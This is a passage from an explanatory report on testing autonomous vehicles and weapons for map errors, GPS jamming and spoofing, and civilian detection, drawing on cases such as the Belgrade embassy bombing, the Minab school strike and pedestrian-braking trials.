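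A map shifted 20 m sideways should be easy to detect because the planned path would run through houses, and the vehicle should not set off. A 20 m shift along the street may be harder to detect. Suppose the street is a row of identical houses, each 10 m wide, and the software looks for a lidar match only within 10 m of the satellite position. The correct match is 20 m away, outside the search area, but the walls also fit two houses back, exactly where the satellite receiver puts the vehicle. The two position estimates then agree, and the vehicle places the next junction 20 m from its real position.

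The direction of the shift therefore matters as much as its size, and a test needs both:

| Shift | Direction | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | Sideways | Stays within 1 m of the correct path and outside the minefield boundary, or stops |
| 2 m | Along the street | Stops short of the junction when traffic is crossing |
| 20 m | Sideways | Refuses to set off |
| 20 m | Along a street of identical houses | Reports the mismatch before the first junction |

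The team should run the test in each row with both position sources, then with the satellite antenna disconnected, then on a stretch without walls. At least one run should go from one of these conditions to another, to catch the sideways jump in the square. A program can make the shifted map in seconds by adding 2 m to every coordinate. A false satellite signal can produce a similar mismatch by making the position wrong while the map is correct.

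### Seeded errors and aged maps

Shifting the whole map tests one kind of error. To test the others, a team can seed the map with errors, recording the type and location of each. It might delete a wall, restore a demolished bridge, relabel a footbridge and lower a hill. The team then measures how many of the errors the vehicle detects, from how far away, and how often it reports an error where the map is right.

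Seeding the map with errors also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose the team plants 20 errors, and the vehicle's checks find 15 of them and six real errors. If the checks find real errors at the same rate as planted ones, the map originally had about 6 × 20/15 = 8 real errors, so about two remain. Like the estimate of hazards missed by both FMEA and STPA, this is probably too low, because people tend to plant obvious errors, such as a missing bridge, before subtle ones, such as a kerb that is 10 cm too high.

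An old map avoids that bias because its errors come from real changes since it was made. The team drives the same route with maps that are a day, a week, a month and a year old and records the map age at which the vehicle starts to fail. The team can use that age to set an expiry date for maps in the vehicle's operating conditions.

The date depends on how fast the town changes. Divide the 4 km route into 40 blocks of 100 m, and suppose each has a 0.5% chance per day of changing enough to matter. The chance that at least one block has changed after *n* days is

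1 − 0.995^(40*n*)

which is 18% after one day and 75% after a week. In a quiet town, the daily chance might be a hundred times smaller and a map could last for months. Shelling destroys neighbouring blocks together, so these figures are only a starting point, but they show why a single expiry date for every town would make little sense.

### Terrain models for small drones

Height errors may be the most dangerous map errors for an aircraft. Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations*, tested a terrain model that helps small drones search for missing people. When the drone detects a person in its camera image, it projects a line from the camera through that point and reports the person's location as where the line meets the modelled ground.

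The model combines US government survey data with satellite images. Its elevation data have a resolution of 1 to 10 m, so a narrow ridge can fall between two measured points. The data also show only bare earth, without trees or buildings, so a drone that relied on them alone to keep a safe height could fly into trees.

Russell Bernal and colleagues moved from simulation to laboratory tests and then to flights over a flat part of a farm and a small gully. They also listed eight sources of error and marked which could affect each step of the task. This narrows the search for the cause when the reported position is wrong. Several tests failed at first, which led the team to redesign algorithms.

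When the drone aimed its camera at a known point, the position it calculated was off by about 1.5 m on average and 4.2 m at most. Height errors stayed below 1 m, even in the gully. But in one set of flights with poor satellite geometry, a drone consistently flew too far to the left and nearly hit some trees. The positions it reported for a detected person were off by more than 10 m.

The drone's own measurements caused much of the trouble. At the flat site, where the model put the ground at 274 to 275 m above sea level, one drone on the ground reported 280 m in one test and 270 and 272 m in another on the same day. If a drone's height is wrong by *h* and its camera points down at an angle *θ* below the horizontal, the position it reports on level ground is wrong by

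*h*/tan *θ*

A height error of 4 m shifts the calculated ground position horizontally by 4 m when the camera points 45 degrees below horizontal, and by 11 m at 20 degrees. A test with the camera pointing almost straight down would therefore hide most of the error.

The field trials also exposed a communications fault. In the laboratory, one drone had reliably sent a person's coordinates to another, but different delays on the farm caused some messages to be lost. The results come from two drones of one model doing one task, over ground with no mountains. They are still useful because they separate errors in the map from errors in the drone's position, which can look identical to an observer.

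### When the map and the sensors disagree

The software should not always follow the sensors when they disagree with the map, even though the sensors are up to date. Following them works for the destroyed bridge, but at the Michigan farm it would have replaced a good ground height with a bad one. On the supply vehicle, the software should not trust a muddy camera that detects no wall over a map that shows one.

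A safer rule is to act on whichever source shows a danger, so the vehicle stops if either the map or the lidar shows a wall across the road or a gap in it. This causes some needless stops. If a wall was demolished last week but is still on the map, the vehicle will stop on a clear street until the operator looks at the picture and lets it continue.

To test the rule, the team has to run the vehicle with a wrong map and working sensors, then with a correct map and faulty sensors, and then with both corrupted, for example with a wall missing from the map and mud on the lens. The log must record which source the software used, because a vehicle that stops at a gap may have stopped for an unrelated reason. Gaps need extra runs because a wall reflects the lidar's pulses, but a hole or a wet road may return nothing.

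Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, had a crash that involved both the map and the car's perception. On 21 May 2024, one of its empty cars hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph (13 km/h) while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix to collect a passenger. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled all 672 of its cars the next month to update their software.

According to Waymo's recall report to the US road safety regulator, the pole stood within the roadway, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface. The perception software had also given the pole a low "damage score", an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do. Either a mapped edge or a higher score would have kept the car away from the pole. Waymo changed both the software and the map.

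A seeded test for this weakness would remove the road edges beside poles, posts and parked machinery from the map, one at a time, to check whether the car still avoids those objects. It would also show how much a good safety record depends on the map, which matters to anyone who wants to use the same software in a less carefully mapped town.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and injuring about 20. People chose the target, and the bombs hit the coordinates they were given. No autonomous system was involved.

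George Tenet, then CIA director, explained the mistake to a congressional committee that July. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 m away. An intelligence officer had its correct street address but no map that showed the building, so he or she estimated its position from the numbering of parallel streets. This led to the wrong building, because the method is meant only for finding your own rough position on the ground.

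Officials checked the coordinates against databases of places that aircraft must not attack. This should have caught the first error, but the databases still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. Tenet added that satellite pictures showed no flag or other marking identifying the building as an embassy. The Chinese government rejected the explanation.

Several databases gave the same reassuring result because they all contained the same old address. They shared a point of failure, as a camera and a lidar do when both depend on one loose power connector. A tester would have found the problem without any flights by changing one embassy's address in the master list and then checking whether each database showed the new one.

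### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, early in the war with Iran, American forces hit a girls' school in the town of Minab, repeating much of what went wrong in Belgrade. Iranian state media put the deaths at 168 children and 14 adults. Several major news organisations have independently reported that outdated data played a part, though President Trump has questioned whether anyone will ever be able to establish what happened. The Pentagon had published no findings by mid-October, when Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that officials would withhold them until after 3 November at the earliest.

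The building had once belonged to an Iranian naval base. A Washington Post analysis of satellite pictures, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, the analyst recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Officials later reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

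Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about severely outdated intelligence. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings were built into the platform staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

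No autonomous weapon chose this target either, but the role of AI in planning is less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Former officials said the same in Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). According to a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*Bloomberg*, 2026), Bloomberg was reporting by September that the Pentagon's inquiry had listed too much trust in AI among the causes, along with old intelligence and late satellite images.

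These accounts can both be true. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a strongly partisan summary of the same Bloomberg report, says some staff expected Maven, the military's AI targeting software, to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Its maker, Palantir, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in them, though it later added a function that looks for such inconsistencies. People may have created the error and then relied on software that nobody had required to catch it. A test with a few deliberately stale records would have revealed that misunderstanding before the war.

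### Testing lists of targets and protected sites

Sensors can rarely show what a building is used for, so the test has to cover the data and the people who maintain it. Testers can enter a correction in one database and time how long it takes to reach the mission-planning system. In the Minab case, it would have taken more than six years.

In another trial, the team hides ten stale records among 200, gives staff the time they would have in a real campaign, and counts how many stale records get through. This test matters most for warnings that staff can dismiss, because people who heed a warning when they have time may click past it when targets are due within the hour. If too many get through, the software should block any target with a stale record until someone has checked a recent picture.

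Planners can estimate how much work blocking would require. American forces hit roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, or one every 86 seconds. If each needed an hour of checking, the work would occupy about 42 analysts around the clock. That is a large team but not an impossible one, and much of the checking could be done before a war begins. Albergotti reports that software can already compare old and new satellite pictures for changes, but that human reviewers would normally request this only after noticing something odd. Running the comparison on every target, without waiting for a reviewer to notice something, would have had a good chance of finding the new walls in Minab but almost no chance of identifying the embassy in Belgrade.

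The supply vehicle also has a list of hospital entrances it must not block and schools it must pass slowly. If a clinic moves into a former shop, the lidar will show only a shopfront, and the vehicle may stop or break down across the clinic's door. A fair test would give the vehicle an expired list and check that, until someone who knows the town has confirmed the entries, it either does not start the trip or drives everywhere as slowly as it would past a school. The test would not require the vehicle to recognise the clinic.

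## What happens under jamming and spoofing, and how can it be tested?

Even a correct map is useful only if the supply vehicle knows where it is on the map. Jamming can block the satellite signal that gives the vehicle its position, the radio link to its operator, or both. Losing the satellite signal does a different kind of harm from losing the radio link.

### Losing the navigation signal or the control link

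Without satellite navigation, the supply vehicle has no direct measurement of its position. It can still estimate its position by matching lidar scans to the map or by dead reckoning. It also loses an accurate clock, because navigation satellites broadcast the time.

Without the control link, the vehicle can still determine its position, but the operator can't change its route, answer its requests for help or stop it. The stop button only sends a radio message, so the vehicle keeps driving if the message doesn't arrive.

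Jamming works at the receiver, so one direction of the link can fail while the other still works. A jammer in the town may drown out the operator's commands at the vehicle, while the vehicle's video still reaches the operator several kilometres away. The operator could then watch the vehicle approach a crowd live, press stop and see no change. Testers should check that the operator's screen shows whether the vehicle has confirmed each command.

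A common remedy is to make the vehicle stop unless it regularly receives a message allowing it to continue. It is hard to choose how long the vehicle should wait for the next message before braking. At 5 m/s with braking of 2 m/s², it travels about 16 m after the last message if the limit is 2 seconds, and about 156 m if the limit is 30 seconds. A short limit protects pedestrians, but it also lets an enemy halt every vehicle in the town with a brief burst of jamming. One compromise is to use a short limit near people and a longer one on empty roads, and to test both. The vehicle must also reject old and forged messages, or an attacker could keep it moving after the operator has tried to stop it.

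The Pentagon's directive requires an autonomous weapon to stop if it can neither stay within its limits nor contact its operator, so it must be able to stop without a command.

### Weak signals and false signals

Satellite navigation signals are easy to jam because the satellites are so far away. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km above the ground, and the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. A jammer 20 km away is 1,000 times closer, so its signal arrives about a million times stronger than a satellite's would at the same transmission power. Hills and buildings block some jamming, so reception can change from one street to the next.

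Spoofing is often worse than jamming because the receiver gives no warning, so nothing triggers a switch to another positioning method. If the false position drifts left, the vehicle steers right to correct an error that doesn't exist. Its log will show it in the middle of the road even when it is driving on the pavement.

Spoofing is provably undetectable in some circumstances, according to Todd Humphreys, who works on satellite navigation at the University of Texas (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, *The Growing Threat of Electronic Warfare in Civilian Airspace*, 2025). Detection is hard because the software can check the satellite position only against another measurement, which has its own error. For example, if dead reckoning is uncertain by 3 m, a false shift of 2 m looks like ordinary drift. Lidar would probably reveal the shift in a street with intact walls, but it might not in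 a square where shelling has flattened the walls.

Spoofing is also common. According to *GNSS Interference*, an article by the pilot-training company FlightSafety, the FAA counted an average of 900 reports a day worldwide in June 2025, which doesn't include spoofing that nobody noticed.

### How quickly dead reckoning goes wrong

Suppose the vehicle's inertial unit measures acceleration with a constant error, or bias, of *b*. After a time *t*, the speed it has computed is wrong by *bt*. The position error is the speed error added up over time, so

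position error = ½*bt*²

A bias of 0.001 m/s², about one ten-thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, produces a position error of 1.8 m after one minute and 180 m after ten, because the error grows with the square of the time. An error of six thousandths of a degree in the software's estimate of which way is down has about the same effect, because the software then counts a little of gravity as forward acceleration.

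Wheel odometry estimates distance by counting turns of the wheels. Its error grows with distance instead of time, so it stops growing while the vehicle waits at a checkpoint. If a heavy load squashes the tyres so that each turn covers 1% less ground than the software assumes, the vehicle will be 3 m short of its computed position after 300 m. Wheels also spin in mud, and counting their turns is a poor way to detect small errors in direction. A heading error of a quarter of a degree moves the vehicle sideways by about 0.4% of the distance it travels.

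For the supply vehicle at 5 m/s, the errors would be:

| Time without satellites | Distance | Inertial unit alone, bias of 0.001 m/s² | Wheel odometry, 1% distance error | Sideways error from a heading 0.25° off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 300 m | 1.8 m | 3 m | 1.3 m |
| 100 seconds | 500 m | 5 m | 5 m | 2.2 m |
| 10 minutes | 3,000 m | 180 m | 30 m | 13 m |
| Whole trip | 4,000 m | 320 m | 40 m | 17 m |

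The inertial unit is more accurate for the first 100 seconds, and wheel measurements are more accurate after that, so good software uses both. For example, when the wheels are still, it can reset the computed speed to zero, but this doesn't remove the position error that has already built up.

The sideways error is the most urgent problem because the vehicle has to stay within 1 m of its path. With a heading error of a quarter of a degree, it drifts 1 m sideways after about 230 m, or 46 seconds. A test that cuts the signal for only half a minute would miss this failure. During a ten-minute outage, the vehicle needs walls or other landmarks that its lidar can match to the map, or it has to stop.

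### Six test cases

The team should run at least six tests, each with a required behaviour that it writes down beforehand:

| Test | What the team does | Required behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss | Cuts off satellite navigation on a straight street | Reports the loss within a second and changes to lidar and dead reckoning without swerving |
| Gradual falsification | Feeds the receiver a position that moves slowly away from the true one | Rejects the false position or stops before it is 1 m off its path |
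| Loss during a critical action | Cuts satellite navigation as the vehicle enters a junction, then repeats the run with the radio | Clears the junction if the lidar shows a free path, then follows its fallback |
| Long outage | Removes satellite navigation for ten minutes, including a stretch without walls | Never computes an error smaller than the true one, and stops before the true error reaches 1 m |
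| Recovery | Restores a true signal in one run and a false one in another | Checks the signal against other sensors, then corrects its position gradually |
| Loss of both signals | Cuts satellite navigation and the radio together | Reaches a marked stopping place within its error limit, or stops at once, without a command |

Testing gradual spoofing requires several runs that falsify the signal at different rates, including very slow ones. The runtime-assurance monitor needs a position source other than the planner's receiver, or it will accept the same false signal as the planner.

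Regaining the satellite signal can also cause problems. After a long outage, the satellite position may be 30 m further along the street than the vehicle's own estimate. If the software accepts the new position all at once, the vehicle may turn or brake sharply. Amiri (2026), in *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture*, warns that abrupt switching between navigation sources can disrupt control. Recovery is also a good moment to spoof the vehicle, because software that expects a large correction may accept a false one. The team should cut the signal again soon after the vehicle recovers, to check that it has not discarded its backup estimate too early.

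When both signals disappear, stopping may be the only fallback. Planners can prepare by marking places along the route where the vehicle may stop without blocking a hospital entrance or a junction. On smooth roads, these places could be 200 m apart, because the vehicle can drive about 230 m before its error reaches the 1 m allowance. On the cobbles described earlier, where the error grew by 6 cm per second, they would have to be no more than about 80 m apart.

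In every test, the team needs to measure the vehicle's true position without relying on satellites, such as with a laser tracker or cameras at surveyed points. Otherwise, the attack may corrupt the test record along with the vehicle's position estimate.

### Cables, shielded chambers and open-air ranges

There are three main ways to create these conditions:

| Method | What it tests | What it leaves out |
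|---|---|---|
| Simulated signals sent through a cable | The receiver and the driving software | The antenna, and reflections from buildings |
| Shielded chamber | The receiver, the antenna and their position on the vehicle | Streets, long distances and normal driving |
| Open-air range | The whole vehicle and its operator, among real terrain | Full control of the signals, and large numbers of runs |

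When the team feeds the attack signal into the receiver through a cable, no signal escapes, so they can repeat an attack thousands of times without affecting anyone else. This suits tests of gradual falsification, which need many runs. But the cable bypasses the antenna, so these tests can't show whether antennas designed to reject signals from the wrong direction actually do so.

A shielded chamber has metal walls that keep radio signals in and a lining that absorbs reflections. Although the chamber is too small for a 4 km drive, the team can transmit real jamming inside it to find out whether the vehicle's body shelters the antenna and whether the jamming also disturbs other electronics.

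A useful compromise is to put the signal simulator on the vehicle and connect it to the receiver by cable. The vehicle then receives a false position while driving over real cobbles and using its real brakes, without the team transmitting anything. The simulator needs accurate measurements of the vehicle's movement to make the false signal change realistically. A small program can delay or discard messages on the control link.

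The team can then save its open-air runs for questions that need them, such as how the antenna performs between buildings or what happens when a signal comes and goes as the vehicle passes each side street. An intermittent link deserves special attention because a message every few seconds may keep resetting the vehicle's timer while the operator's picture is too old to use.

### Too few realistic jammers

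The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) found in *Test and Evaluation Resources* that no US open-air range had enough transmitters, or enough kinds of transmitter, to reproduce a major opponent's GPS and data-link jammers. It also reported difficulty in jamming and spoofing GPS often, and at several ranges at once, in some cases because of FAA regulations. A more recent edition still calls for more jammers of more kinds, and for better simulation of realistic conditions for autonomous systems, with their real hardware and software in the loop.

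The earlier edition adds that ranges often lack the instruments to record which signals were present during a test, so testers may not be able to tell why a system did badly. If the supply vehicle stopped during a trial, they might not know whether jamming or a software fault had caused it.

A trial in Alaska in June 2025 ran into several of these problems. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which helps the Pentagon adopt commercial technology, wanted to test long-range attack drones under jamming. Trent Emeneker, who leads several of its autonomy projects, had started looking for a site the previous summer. He told the defence technology outlet C4ISRNET that Ukraine was the first choice because nowhere else offered better testing. But DIU couldn't realistically get approval for an official trial there, and other countries had restrictions similar to those in the United States. DIU chose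 Alaska because the range was remote and had almost 21 hours of daylight a day.

The soldiers' jamming equipment was mostly more than 20 years old. The army had bought it for Iraq and Afghanistan, and it was poorly suited to modern control links, which can change frequency. During the four-day trial in Alaska, the organisers shifted their focus from control links to satellite navigation, against which the equipment worked better. A drone that kept its control link during the trial would therefore have shown little about how it would cope with a modern opponent.

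In a trial reported in Defense News' *Jammed and confused* (2025), a drone from the American company AV repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and finally crashed into a hill, although its navigation didn't depend on satellites. A drone from another company, Dragoon, flew past its target and caught fire when it hit the ground. Both drones came closer to their targets by the end of the trial.

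Emeneker said it was too early to tell how much of this was due to jamming and how much to software bugs. Most of the companies were flying their systems outside a laboratory for the first time. They were also expected to fix problems overnight and try again, which is a good way to improve a prototype but makes the results harder to interpret, because if the software and the jamming both change between two flights, nobody can tell which change made the difference. To measure the effect of jamming, a team should freeze the software and fly the same route several times with the jammers on and off.

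*11th Airborne Division Conducts Groundbreaking UAS Experimentation in Alaska* (Roth, December 2025) reports that the same army division later held another electronic-warfare event with drone companies near Fort Greely, Alaska. Repeated access matters because a company that gets four days on a range may spend most of them finding faults it could have found in a laboratory.

### Evidence from Ukraine

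In Ukraine, attacks on drones are so frequent that testers should treat them as normal operating conditions. *Ukrainian producer that neutralized more than 7,000 drones over 100 square kilometers* (Mukhina, 2026) is an October report on a company called Phantom Defense. The headline figure covers one year and works out to about 19 drones a day, or one per square kilometre every five days.

That figure describes the company's own product, and it may include drones brought down by something other than jamming. To calculate a success rate, a tester would also need to know how many drones got through. The figure is better evidence of how often drones encounter countermeasures than of how well any particular jammer works.

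Ukrainian companies can also test against a real opponent. Two of them had contracts in the same DIU project as AV and Dragoon and were flying their drones in operations in Ukraine. Defense News reported that by July 2025 one had met the project's test requirements and a Russian attack had destroyed the other's factory. The comparison with the American companies is loose, because they flew in different places against different jamming. Still, the Ukrainian companies could test and revise their drones far more often. American companies can go to Ukraine too, but C4ISRNET reported that the logistics are too difficult for most small ones.

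The United States has since brought some of that experience to its own ranges. Phantom Defense built the counter-drone environment for Gauntlet II, a Pentagon competition for small drones, and was invited to continue. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reported in September that the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winning companies. Hiring an opponent with recent combat experience is a sensible answer to the old equipment in Alaska. The tests are also worth repeating whenever the enemy's methods change, because in an order that large, thousands of drones may share the same weakness.

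Ground robots in Ukraine also lose communications. A robot that follows a scanned route, as one did for almost 20 km, has less need for a control link. But the operator still needs a way to stop the robot, and the robot needs a safe response when no message arrives.

### The air ambulance crash in New Mexico

Open-air jamming can endanger people who have nothing to do with the test. On 14 May 2026, an air ambulance crashed into the Capitan Mountains in New Mexico while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. Two pilots and two flight nurses died. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) gives this sequence:

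| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 a.m. | The pilot reports that the aircraft has lost GPS and asks for a heading |
| About 12:05 | An air traffic supervisor asks the military to stop jamming |
| 12:07 | The aircraft's tracking data return to their normal rate |
| 12:08 | The crew reports seeing Ruidoso, and the controller then clears the aircraft for a visual approach |
| About 12:10 | The supervisor tells the military that it can resume jamming |
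| 12:15 | The aircraft hits the mountain |

The preliminary report establishes that the aircraft lost GPS during the jamming and that three other aircraft reported the same problem, but it doesn't establish why the aircraft hit the mountain. The sky was clear but there was no moonlight, and the crew had chosen to land by sight. In *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (ABC News, 2026), retired airline pilot John Cox told the Associated Press that losing GPS should not by itself cause the loss of an aircraft. The final report is due in 2027.

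Other accounts vary in how much they attribute to jamming. The Interior Department's safety bulletin, *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), says jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation, but not that it caused the crash. Gabe Vasquez, a member of Congress from New Mexico, went further in a letter to the transportation and defence secretaries, writing that preliminary reports indicated a "significant role" for jamming in altering the flight path and instruments (Vasquez, 2026). The investigation was still open in November.

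The military had warned pilots in a notice that the jamming might make GPS unavailable within 210 nautical miles (389 km) of the test site, even 50 feet above the ground. A circle of that size covers more land than California. At high altitude, the radius was 366 nautical miles (678 km).

A warning may not be enough if the jamming takes too long to stop. Pilots can ask controllers to "stop buzzer", a phrase that *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, describes as a stopgap. In the King Air case, more than four minutes passed between the pilot's report and the supervisor's call to the military. A test team should rehearse that call before transmitting, measure how long the jammers take to shut down, and agree on who may restart them. Whether or not jamming contributed to the crash, a more cautious rule would have kept the jammers off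 until the aircraft had landed.

Testing against spoofing may add to the danger. Humphreys, who has taken part in GPS tests at the nearby White Sands Missile Range, says that the army has surrounded some spoofing tests with powerful jammers so that the false signals don't mislead civilian aircraft. Humphreys thinks this "cover jamming" probably affected the air ambulance, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026). The NTSB has not confirmed this inference. If it is right, a spoofing test can require more jamming than a jamming test, which is a strong reason to use cables and chambers wherever they are adequate.

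In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Director of GPS Innovation Alliance warns of risks to civilians* that Lisa Dyer, who heads the alliance, said aviation safety records include tests for which pilots received no warning. The alliance has suggested finding a larger test range, but this would help only if the range were also remote, which would make it harder for small companies to reach. More realistic jamming therefore partly conflicts with better protection for other users, and the cheapest way to ease the conflict is to transmit less.

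### Trials of navigation without satellites

Jamming does less harm to a vehicle that can navigate without satellites, but developers report their results in ways that are hard to compare. In June 2026, DIU and Honeywell Aerospace tested magnetic navigation on an Embraer 170 jet between Seattle and southern Alaska. The system measures small variations in the Earth's magnetic field and matches them to a map. Harper (2026) reports in *DIU, Honeywell Aerospace flight-test quantum sensing technology for aircraft navigation* that after 4 hours and 23 minutes over the ocean without GPS, the system was 89% more accurate than traditional backup methods.

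A test team can't work out the aircraft's position error from a percentage alone. An 89% reduction leaves an error of 1.1 km if the backup position was wrong by 10 km, and 110 m if it was wrong by 1 km. Either might be good enough to bring an aircraft within sight of an airport, but the supply vehicle has a limit of 1 m. The method also depends on an accurate magnetic map, so it needs to be tested with a wrong one.

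Amiri tested a different approach for a small drone, entirely in simulation. The drone took off, flew towards its destination and landed without satellite navigation, using software that estimated its position from inertial, magnetic, pressure and airspeed sensors. Amiri withheld the drone's true position from this software and used it only to measure the error. Every trial should do the same, because software with even indirect access to the true position can seem more accurate than it is. Amiri also points out that a low average error doesn't prove that a drone reached its destination. A drone could follow a path of exactly the right shape but 50 m to one side.

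Work on ground vehicles is closer to what the supply vehicle needs. In *Can inertial navigation make ground-robot swarms real?*, Tucker (2026) reported in October that two startups were fitting small wheeled robots with a navigation package that doesn't use GPS. A buyer should ask for the largest sideways error over a 4 km drive, with a full load on rough ground and no walls for the lidar to match. The buyer should also ask for the software's own estimate of the error at that moment, because the vehicle will use that estimate to decide whether to stop.

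## Can testing show that a system will recognise and spare civilians?

A vehicle with a correct map and an accurate position can still hit someone it fails to detect. To spare civilians, an autonomous system must detect people, and an armed one must also judge whether it may lawfully attack them. Testers can measure detection because everyone can agree afterwards whether someone was in the road. The judgement depends on the situation, the person's conduct and sometimes their intentions, so two experienced officers may watch the same recording and disagree.

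The supply vehicle only has to detect people, because it should stop for soldiers and civilians alike. A weapon that detects people well but is bad at telling civilians from combatants may be worse than one that detects people poorly, because it will find more people to attack by mistake.

### The legal rules

Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that also requires legal reviews of new weapons, sets out the five rules of the law of war that matter most here. Most of them apply to every state as customary law.

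| Rule | What it requires | What a test can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting | How often the system selects role-players who are acting as civilians |
| Doubt | Treat a person as a civilian if their status is in doubt | Whether the system holds fire in ambiguous scenes |
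| Precautions | Do everything feasible to check the target and limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected | Whether it stops when a civilian appears after it has chosen a target |
| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | How accurately it counts the people nearby |
| Wounded and surrendering people | Do not attack anyone who is clearly out of the fight | Whether it recognises raised hands, a white flag or a person too badly hurt to fight |

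The last column covers only part of each rule. A trial can show that a weapon correctly counts 12 people in a courtyard. But no instrument can measure whether killing them to destroy a particular radar would be excessive, because that depends on how much the radar matters to the commander that day.

A person's legal protection can also change within seconds. A man firing a rifle at the start of a short video is a lawful target, but he is protected by the end if he has dropped it and raised his hands. A shepherd who carries the same rifle to guard sheep may never have been a lawful target.

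The United States is not a party to the protocol and for many years did not accept its rule on doubt. In 2023, the Pentagon added a similar presumption to its Law of War Manual, which gives American test teams a reason to check what a weapon does when a target's status is in doubt.

### Dummies, role-players and artificial scenes

Testers have four main ways to present people to a system:

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
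|---|---|---|
| Dummies on a closed range | The team can repeat a dangerous encounter exactly | A dummy has one shape and a few ways of moving |
| Role-players | Real people hesitate, run and carry things | Nobody can ask them to step in front of a moving vehicle |
| Recorded scenes | The streets, weather and clothing are real | The people cannot react to the system, and rare cases are missing |
| Synthetic scenes | Software can produce thousands of variations | The detector may respond differently to computer-generated people |

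Role-players can take part more safely if a person drives the vehicle while its software runs in the background and only records what it would have done. To test a weapon, the team can replace the gun with a camera that records where the gun would have fired.

The people in the tests should be as varied as the people in the town:

| Case | Why it is difficult |
|---|---|
| Children | They are small, change direction suddenly and disappear behind parked cars |
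| People lying down | They are low and have an unfamiliar outline |
| Wheelchair users | The software may classify the chair as a bicycle or an object |
| Crowds | People hide one another, so the software counts too few |
| Night | The camera picture has less contrast |
| Unusual clothing | Ponchos, blankets and reflective strips change a person's outline |

Tests should include extra runs for people lying down, because in the field many of them will be wounded. Suppose the supply vehicle's lidar scans in horizontal lines 0.4 degrees apart. At 20 m, the lines are about 14 cm apart, so about 12 of them hit a standing adult. Only one or two hit someone lying on the road, perhaps 25 cm high, and the software could easily misclassify that person as a kerb or a piece of rubble.

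Each group of civilians needs its own pass mark because an average can hide a high failure rate in one group. If one person in 50 uses a wheelchair, a detector that finds everyone else but only half of the wheelchair users still scores 99%.

Militaries test some systems in populated places only late in the process. Falcon Peak, a series of US exercises for equipment that stops hostile drones, has run four times since October 2024. Vincent (2026), in *Northcom's next counter-drone demo will be its first in an urban area*, reports that the fifth will be the first to focus on a dense city. Brigadier General Jason Rueschhoff, who directs operations at the command that runs the series, said collateral damage would be the main concern, but gave no date or location. Starting in the desert, where a falling drone is unlikely to hit anyone, is sensible as long as nobody treats the results as approval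 for use in a city.

### Reflective clothing at night

Tests of ordinary cars show how much a pedestrian's clothing can affect automatic braking. Kidd and Spivey of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, tested three small SUVs that brake automatically for pedestrians (*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, 2025). Each drove at 40 km/h in the dark towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk. The dummy wore black, white, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips at the joints. They also varied the street lighting, from none to the level US guidance recommends for crosswalks.

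The cars hit the dummy in 59% of the 167 trials. The Subaru Forester hit it in 2% of its trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The Honda never slowed for the reflective jacket or the strips under any lighting. The Mazda never slowed for the strips either, although it cut its speed by an average of 30% when the dummy wore plain black clothes on an unlit road.

Strips at the joints help human drivers recognise the movement of a body. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars' software may have treated the strips as separate objects instead of parts of one person. They also warn that standard test dummies may encourage manufacturers to design for the dummy. A detector can become very good at recognising one adult in one outfit, so the independent test set that the Pentagon's manual requires should show many kinds of people and clothing.

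Later results are better overall but just as uneven. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a report by the American motoring association, describes tests of four cars at the same speed. At night, they avoided the dummy this often:

| Car | Ordinary clothing | High-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
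| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

When AAA ran the night test on earlier versions of these models in 2019, none avoided the dummy in any of 16 runs, so avoiding it 60% of the time is a large improvement. Dressing the dummy in high-visibility clothing slightly raised the overall avoidance rate, even though the Accord no longer reacted to it at all.

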